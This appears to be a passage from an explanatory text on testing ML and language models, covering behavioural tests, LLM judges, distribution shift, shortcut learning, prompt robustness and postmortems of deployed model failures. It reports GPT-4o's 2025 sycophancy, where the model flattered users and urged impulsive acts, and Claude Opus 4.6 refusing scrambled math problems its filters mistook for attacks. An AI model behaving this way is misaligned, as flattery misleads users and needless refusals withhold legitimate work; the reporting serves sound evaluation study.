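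For the clinic's spam filter, one such relation is that adding the sender to the address book must not raise the filter's estimate that a message is spam. Testing this relation exposes the harm from correcting the reversed address-book lookup without retraining the filter. With the bias still at −2.0 and the address-book weight at +1.2, the filter gives the clinic's message a 62% chance of being spam when the clinic is not in the address book and 85% when it is. The test therefore fails, and the developer doesn't need to label any messages to run it. Qin and colleagues' comparisons work on the same principle, since the scores should match whatever the right answer is.

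A metamorphic test might check that a filter gives the same verdict when "Monday" in a message is replaced with "Tuesday". Such tests can't detect errors that affect both outputs alike, so a filter that blocks everything would pass. The expected relation may also have exceptions. Changing the day should rarely change the verdict, but it could matter in a message about a sale that ends on Monday.

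A behavioural test suite combines such relations with ordinary examples, groups them by the ability they test, and sets a requirement for each group. A small suite for the spam filter might look like this.

| Group | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cases | An appointment reminder from a known sender | Deliver all of them |
| Irrelevant changes | The same reminder with another weekday | Same verdict in 99% of pairs |
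| Changes with a known direction | Sender added to the address book | Probability of spam never rises |
| Past failures | The clinic's "Parking is free" message | Deliver all of them |

A failure in one group gives the developer a place to start looking, which a drop in overall accuracy does not. But the suite covers only the abilities someone thought to test, and the team chooses the percentages.

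### Language models as judges

For summaries, advice and conversation, many teams ask a second language model to grade the output. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes the practice at the travel company Airbnb. Simple code first checks features such as length and format. Each model judge then assesses one quality, such as whether an answer keeps to the source documents, and people handle difficult cases and check the judges. Before trusting a judge, a team should compare its grades with human labels on 50 to 100 examples and revise its instructions until agreement reaches the high 80s or 90s per cent.

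Agreement alone can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time and never finds a failure. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Girme and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so kappa is zero. Girme and colleagues also insist that the examples include bad answers. Even so, with only 60 examples, an agreement of 88% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 88% is probably too high if the team used those same examples to revise the judge's instructions.

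A judge's errors distort the failure rate it reports. If a fraction f of answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, the reported rate is

0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

When 5% of answers are bad, the judge flags 14% of all answers as bad, and about two-thirds of those flags are false. If the developer reduces the true rate to 3%, the flagged rate falls to 12.4%, so a real drop of 2 percentage points appears as 1.6. If the new version also writes in a style that the judge wrongly penalises, the flagged rate can rise even though the answers have improved.

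Human judges are not always more reliable. DoorDash, a delivery company, had people label whether stores matched searches written in everyday language, and trained a model on the labels. The model ranked a matching store above a non-matching one only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. DoorDash concluded that the labels were inconsistent. A weak model could produce the same score, so the company also had a language model grade the same pairs of searches and stores to find out whether the labels or the trained model caused the problem.

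### How Airbnb reduced the noise

Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how these errors added up in another part of Airbnb's work. The team compared models by having a judge score their outputs against reference answers, which a language model also wrote. About three-quarters of the reference answers changed each time the team regenerated them from identical inputs, and the same judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs. The team was looking for real improvements of 1% to 3%, so a 2% gain could come from the new model, the judge or the references.

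The team stored every result rather than asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, which would cost more and could still be wrong if the judge tends to give the wrong verdict. The system keeps each reference answer with the input and settings that produced it, and each score with the input, the model's output, the judge's settings and the measure. When the same combination comes up again, the system returns the stored result. A new model therefore needs fresh scores only where its output is new, and more than half of the outputs from the models they compared were identical strings. An interrupted evaluation can also continue from where it stopped.

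Storing scores works for the same reason as giving both versions the same cases. Two models with the same output get the same score, so any error in it cancels out of the comparison. If half of the outputs match and the judge is equally noisy on all of them, the standard deviation of the difference falls by about 29%. Where the outputs differ, a score that is wrong by chance stays in the store and affects every later comparison. The method makes results repeatable without making the judge more accurate. Saberidokht's team also checks whether a conclusion holds with a different judge, which tests for some of the errors that storage preserves. The article reports the gain in speed but not how much noise remained.

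### Randomness in ordinary software

Programmers had to test uncertain outputs long before language models. Simulations draw random numbers, and a program's running time varies with whatever else the computer is doing. To find out whether a change made a program slower, an engineer runs both versions many times on the same tasks and compares the times statistically. The formulas for choosing a sample size are the same for trained models and rule-based software. Hydari and Iqbal draw a similar parallel with Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates results from random samples and is reproducible if the seed, the program and the numerical environment stay the same.

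A program that uses randomness usually has a specification, which a trained model often lacks. A program that shuffles three cards should produce each of the six possible orders one-sixth of the time, and a tester can check this by counting. A simulation that estimates π has a known answer, and its typical error should halve when the number of samples quadruples. Even if a company chooses an arbitrary limit for running time, a clock can measure whether the program meets it. A team testing a model's summaries has to decide what makes a summary good and find a judge who can apply that standard before it can count the failures.

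This difference depends more on the task than on whether a program learned its behaviour. When a language model writes code that must pass a set of tests, or solves a problem with a numerical answer, the specification is clear and the only remaining difficulty is statistical. Kästner observed that ordinary software often lacks an exact specification too. Learned models are more often used for tasks without one, because a programmer who could write exact rules would have less need for a model.

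When a team's experts disagree about a label, Girme and colleagues advise settling the disagreement before automating anything, which in effect writes part of the missing specification. The standard the experts agree on may still be wrong. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* therefore uses such evaluations to discard weak candidates, and relies on experiments with real users to test whether the rest have the intended effect.

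## Why does a model that passed its tests fail on slightly different inputs?

A held-out test, usually on a random part of the collected data, estimates how often a model will be right on new examples from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning the same kinds of input, in the same proportions, with the same right answers. The contract doesn't cover inputs from outside that distribution and, because it concerns an average, it doesn't cover any particular group of inputs within it.

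Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 98% of messages from companies and 80% of messages from individuals. If 90% of the test messages come from companies, its accuracy on the test is 96.2%. In an office where only half of the mail comes from companies, its accuracy falls to 89%.

### Three ways the data can change

Let x be an input, y its right answer, and p(x, y) the probability that the two occur together. This probability can be split in two ways:

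p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three types of distribution shift using p(y | x), the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y), the probability of an input given its class.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for each input | A model that detects COVID-19 from coughs receives recordings from a new kind of microphone |
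| Label shift | How common each class is | What each class looks like | Spam falls from half of all mail to a tenth |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | How often each input occurs | Users who used to welcome a shop's newsletters now consider them spam |

The cough example comes from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). Covariate shift can harm a trained model because the model is an approximation, and the optimiser does little to make it accurate on inputs that rarely occur in training. A model that had the right answer for every possible input would not be harmed.

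Label shift is the easiest of the three to correct. Suppose half of the clinic filter's training messages were spam, but only a tenth of its real mail is. The odds of spam before reading a message fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the filter should divide its odds for every message by nine. It gave the clinic's message a 62% chance of being spam, or odds of 1.65:1. Dividing by nine gives 0.18:1, or 15%, so the filter lets the message through. The developer can do this without retraining by lowering the model's bias term by ln 9, about 2.2. The correction works only if the filter was well calibrated and spam and legitimate messages each still look as they did in training.

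Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and answers, is the hardest type of shift to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no model can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind without learning about them, for instance from new labelled examples. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift accounts for most of the lost performance in a wide range of real cases.

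### How a shortcut passes the test

A model can also fail because it learned the wrong rule from the start. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, and 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right on 95% of these photographs. One that uses only the animal is right 90% of the time on any background.

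| Test photographs | Classifier that uses the background | Classifier that uses the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, from the same collection | 95% | 90% |
| Background unrelated to the animal | 50% | 90% |
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | 0% | 90% |

The background classifier is right exactly when the background matches the animal. If the two are unrelated and the classes are equally common, it is right half the time. This problem doesn't show up in the held-out score, because the background matches the animal in 95% of the held-out photographs, just as in the training set. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will pick the wrong one.

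In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on held-out images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the held-out test, because the moons were smaller.

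Among 1,000 held-out photographs of cows and camels, about 50 have the wrong background, and the background classifier gets all of them wrong. A developer who looked at those 50 separately would find the shortcut. The star and moon images contained no such exceptions, so no analysis of the held-out set could have revealed the shortcut there. Collecting more images in the same way wouldn't help, because the new images would have the same pattern. The classifiers that learned to recognise a training program instead of its fault used a similar shortcut.

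### A pneumonia detector at a new hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. The model's score was how often it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

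Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, scores 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. A second network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

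To test whether the network used this information, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Held-out score | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
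| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the held-out score rose but the network did no better in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall in its column could be chance, but the gap between the two columns in the lower rows is too large to be chance. The shortcut may not explain all of the original drop, because the hospitals also differed in their equipment, the share of X-rays labeled positive, and what the labels meant. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

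A similar problem has occurred outside experiments, in a widely used model. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an outside test in which the model scored 0.63 on the same kind of ranking measure, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its scores across several such tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders help to predict sepsis but don't give much warning.

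Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had changed the type of model, and each health system had tuned it on its own past records, so we can't tell from the study which change helped more. The new version still needs local settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37.

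Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always cause a large drop in its ranking score. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of intensive-care models, found a smaller average drop than its authors expected. But a small drop in the ranking score can hide practical harm. In one sepsis competition, the score dropped only slightly at a new hospital, yet a measure that rewarded timely warnings showed that using the models there was worse than making no predictions.

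### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which suggests that shortcuts aren't the only problem. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Take the taxi meter that charges for both distance and time, and suppose every trip in the data took exactly two minutes per kilometre. Three formulas then fit every trip perfectly, including any held-out ones:

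| Formula | Prediction for 8 km in 9 minutes |
|---|---|
| 3 + 4 × kilometres | 35 |
| 3 + 2 × kilometres + 1 × minutes | 28 |
| 3 + 2 × minutes | 21 |

Only the middle formula is the real tariff. Many formulas fit the data equally well, so the one gradient descent finds depends on the starting weights. The random seed sets those weights and therefore determines what the model predicts on an empty road.

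D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
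| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the held-out test, but their scores on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's held-out score did little to predict its scores on these stress tests. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million images was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy on low-contrast images still varied by 1.9 points from copy to copy. In another experiment, ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease differed only in how the last stage of training started. Two of them had similar calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

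These results date from 2020, and later findings on language models are more mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that most runs developed very similarly, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did, and agreement was worse on rare words. Larger models may therefore have less of this problem. However, these studies measure general agreement more than behaviour under stress tests, and repeating D'Amour's experiment on the largest current models would mean paying to train each of them many times.

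Changing the random seed can also change individual answers when the average score barely moves. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, larger training sets made no difference to the average score, but the answers to 6.2% of the test items still changed with the seed.

### How much does wording matter to language models now?

People phrase the same request to a language model in many different ways, make typing mistakes and include irrelevant details. In most recent tests, such variation lowers the accuracy of the leading models by a few percentage points, far less than it did for older models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wording for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights.

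Some of that instability came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models using 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Scored this way, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Overall accuracy can stay steady even when results on individual questions change. People who checked a sample of the answers gave the same verdict for all 12 templates on only 73% of the questions.

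*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The table shows how many points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typing mistakes, spacing, missing small words | Extra symbols around the question | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
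| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Picking the most harmful change in each group makes the drops larger than a typical user would see. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may be tidier than what people write. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. Its average drop on the most damaging changes to words shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

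Stronger models cope well even with severe distortion, at least in mathematics. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or interleaving two problems, and explained in the prompt how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A developer who saw only the scores might try to improve Claude's reasoning, even though refusals caused most of the loss.

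Irrelevant details can also make a model fail. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a 2023 problem about finding Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. A model that could solve the problem failed once someone added a sentence about the age of Claire's father.

In *BanglaMATH* (2025), details of this kind still misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school mathematics in Bangla. Claims of fragility need checking too. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test, changes the names and numbers in school math problems, and the paper introducing it took the resulting drop in scores as evidence that models don't really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models and found a statistically significant effect for only 8. The changed problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which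 explained part or all of the drop in several cases.

Some newer tests find no reliable average effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object, and detected no consistent change in the choices of four models. Individual labels can still change, though. When *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reworded the instructions for sorting 1,000 work tasks by their exposure to automation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept between 84% and 89% of its yes-or-no labels. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each level of exposure, so it may have had more borderline cases than usual.

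A developer has to vary a prompt's wording to find failures on slightly different inputs, because repeating the same prompt will not reveal them. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models pick 20 genes from a list. Each prompt gave nearly the same picks every time, but two similar prompts sometimes led to very different picks. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes an instruction that made Qwen3-8B repeat the answer template in 43.8% of its outputs instead of filling it in. Testing six wordings on six models showed that the fault came from combining that wording with certain models.

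### The worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. Suppose an image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others, which moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1. That can raise a probability from 38% to 62%, even though the change to the image is barely visible.

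Attackers can do something similar with text. *MSCR* (2025) searched for single-word replacements in mathematics problems that would cause errors, and significantly reduced the accuracy of nearly all the models it tested. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a model to write misleading hints, which typically begin with a correct step and then introduce a false one. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the training. Testing a model with random typing mistakes reveals little about this kind of risk, because an attacker looks for the rare change that works.

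### Finding the cause

Suppose a second clinic adopts the learned spam filter. The filter blocked 2% of legitimate messages in the held-out test, but at the new clinic it blocks 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The developer first checks that the new clinic's software prepares messages the same way as the training code, since an ordinary coding mistake could also cause this increase.

The next step is to compare the new inputs with the training data, one feature at a time. For a numerical feature, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the training messages but only 30% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the statistic is at least 0.4. Engineers can run these comparisons continuously while a system is in use. But a difference in the inputs may be harmless. In one task in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction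 Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), half the features differed significantly between training and test data, yet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) warns that measures of shift can suggest a cause but can't establish one.

The developer therefore also looks for groups of inputs on which the filter does badly.

| Legitimate messages | Number | Blocked | Share blocked |
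|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders with a booking link | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everything else | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

A model can look bad on a small group by chance. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a skin-disease classifier and found that the versions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. To check whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the variation in the resulting random groups. For one skin type, chance would produce that much variation only 3% of the time, while the other three they checked were consistent with chance. Because they had checked four groups, they treated the result as exploratory.

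To find out why the filter blocks the reminders, the developer changes one property at a time, for example replacing "Click here to confirm" with "Reply to confirm" and leaving the rest of the message unchanged. If 50 of the 60 blocked reminders now arrive, the filter was relying heavily on "click". If the developer had also shortened the messages, the result would have been ambiguous, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

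The filter may have a data gap, meaning too few messages of this kind in the training set, or it may have learned a shortcut. A developer can help distinguish the two causes by adding "click" to ordinary letters that the filter handles well. If the filter starts blocking those letters, it treats the word as a sign of spam everywhere, which points to a shortcut. If only booking reminders fail, whatever their wording, a gap is more likely. The two causes overlap, because a model often learns a shortcut when the training data lack counterexamples, such as cows on sand.

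The repair depends on whether the failure comes from a gap in the training data or a shortcut. Adding examples of booking reminders should fill a gap, but fixing a shortcut requires removing the clue or adding examples that break its link to the label. Fixing a shortcut can look like a mistake because the held-out score may be lower. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained on balanced hospitals had the lowest held-out score, so a team that looked only at that score would have rejected the better training set.

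Finally, the developer tests the repair with several random seeds and on new messages, as after any search for better settings. Some of the messages should come from a third clinic, since a filter that now works at two clinics may have learned patterns specific to those two.

### Rules outside their assumptions

Rule-based software also fails when the world changes, as SpamAssassin's date rule did in 2010. The clinic's rule against "free" and "click" would block booking reminders as readily as the learned filter would, and a spammer can evade it by writing "fr3e". A language model would probably still recognise the word, so learned systems can be more reliable than rules when inputs vary in ways nobody listed.

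Rules have the advantage that a person can read many of their assumptions. The SpamAssassin pattern showed which years it covered. Anyone who reads the clinic's three rules can see that changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" will never affect the verdict. To check the same thing in a large neural network, a developer can usually only test many examples. Ordinary programs can also reject invalid inputs, such as a date with a thirteenth month. Unless someone adds a separate check, a classifier trained only on cows and camels will give a photograph of a bus a probability for each animal, and may be confident that it shows one of them.

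Ordinary code can contain assumptions that the programmer never wrote down, such as that all names fit in 30 characters or that every message is in English. These can go unnoticed until an input violates them, but the engineer can then usually trace that input to the line that mishandled it. By contrast, the researchers needed a new set of training runs to show that the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a clue.

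## How were failures of deployed language models traced?

The researchers who suspected that the pneumonia network was recognising hospitals could train new networks to check. A company whose chatbot has got worse starts with only complaints, many of them contradictory, about a service that millions of people use. The cause may be in the weights or in the serving software, which runs the weights on many processors and picks each token. It may also be in the product, which adds instructions and controls how much of a conversation the model receives.

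OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published accounts of four such investigations. OpenAI traced its two failures to the rewards it used in training, and Anthropic traced its two to software, settings and instructions around the model.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

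OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further, first on good example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals. Developers test many small changes separately and then combine them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

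Suppose the existing signals score a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 1.2 points in favour of the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.8 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead, and training then makes flattery more likely.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. It scored the model on fixed sets of questions, tested its safety (mainly against malicious users) and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related habits. The scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up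 and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the extra flattery then looks like an improvement in the test. Hugging Face's small training runs had hidden the repeated seed in much the same way, because every run in the comparison had the same fault.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The good numbers were no reason to dismiss the testers' unease, because they didn't measure sycophancy. In general, though, a vague feeling is weak evidence against good numbers, and a company that always acted on such feelings would block many good updates.

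By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's opening instruction, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback showed that something in the update caused the fault, but not which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no ablation of the individual changes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The published evidence supports the new reward signal only as a plausible main cause.

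### Three serving faults at once

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. At the end of the month, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.1 had given some worse answers for 56.5 hours after an upgrade to the software that runs it. Writing about this confirmed case, the software developer Willison (2025) remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults, all of them outside the weights.

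The earliest fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

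The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 0.8% of messages are misrouted and every user sends 50. If the system picks a server separately for each message, a third of users get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one. If each user's first server handles all 50 messages, 0.8% of users get 50 bad answers in a row and the rest get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, so some users could correctly report that Claude had become much worse while others correctly reported no change.

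The second fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, or a piece of code might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic found the cause and reversed the change to the setting on 2 September. A program can easily recognise stray characters, and Anthropic now tests for them before each release.

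The third fault was especially hard to diagnose. To choose a token, the serving software ranks the candidates by probability and discards the least likely ones. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that on TPUs the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list when the temperature was zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so two steps could rank different tokens first when they needed to match. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the software found the top candidates by an approximate method, and the bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

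Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Your appointment is on" and gives "Monday" a probability of 90%, "Tuesday" 6% and "Thursday" 4%. If the software around the model then loses "Monday" and rescales the rest, "Tuesday" has a 60% chance and "Thursday" 40%, so the output will be wrong even though the model calculated the right answer.

This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. It was an extreme example of what Avižienis and colleagues call an elusive fault, one that engineers can't trigger at will. Anthropic's engineers did isolate it in a short program that gave the wrong result on a TPU and the right one on an ordinary processor. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. As a permanent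 fix, they switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks missed the faults, as did its usual practice of releasing a change to a small group first. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the score. An average over the whole service also dilutes a fault that affects few requests. If misrouted requests lost 10 points of accuracy, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points when 16% were. Even the larger drop is within the noise of many test sets.

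Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change, the engineers did not immediately see the link. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped the engineers identify and isolate the faults.

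Anthropic responded mainly by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a software developer, objected that ordinary unit tests seemed to be missing (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*). His criticism is fair for the ranking fault, because an assertion can compare a ranked list of numbers with the known correct order without anyone judging text quality. But a simple test might still have missed the fault, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and neighbouring operations.

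Failures that produce error messages are much quicker to find, because a server can count failed requests automatically but returns a poor answer in the same way as a good one. On 14 December 2025, another routing mistake at Anthropic caused requests to fail outright for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several models failed. Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes after the failures began and ended them within two hours, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). By contrast, the misrouting of August 2025 went unfixed for 30 days.

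### A programming assistant that forgot its reasons

Complaints about Claude Code began again in early March 2026 and continued for six weeks. The symptoms varied widely with the date and the features people used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product; the model's weights had not changed.

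| Change | In place (2026) | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | Forgetfulness and repetition, because of a bug |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words | Worse code |

The first case resulted from a deliberate change rather than a malfunction. At the high setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had shown that the medium setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Many users disagreed. They could have changed the setting themselves, and Anthropic added several reminders, but most stayed on medium until the company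 made high the default again. A better test would not have helped much, since the existing ones had already detected the drop in capability.

The second change contained an ordinary coding mistake. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an earlier edit. The service also caches a processed copy of recent conversations to save computing. After an hour without activity, that copy has usually gone, and the service has to process the whole conversation again. Engineers tried to reduce this work by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the code deleted even the reasoning behind that task, and Claude continued without it.

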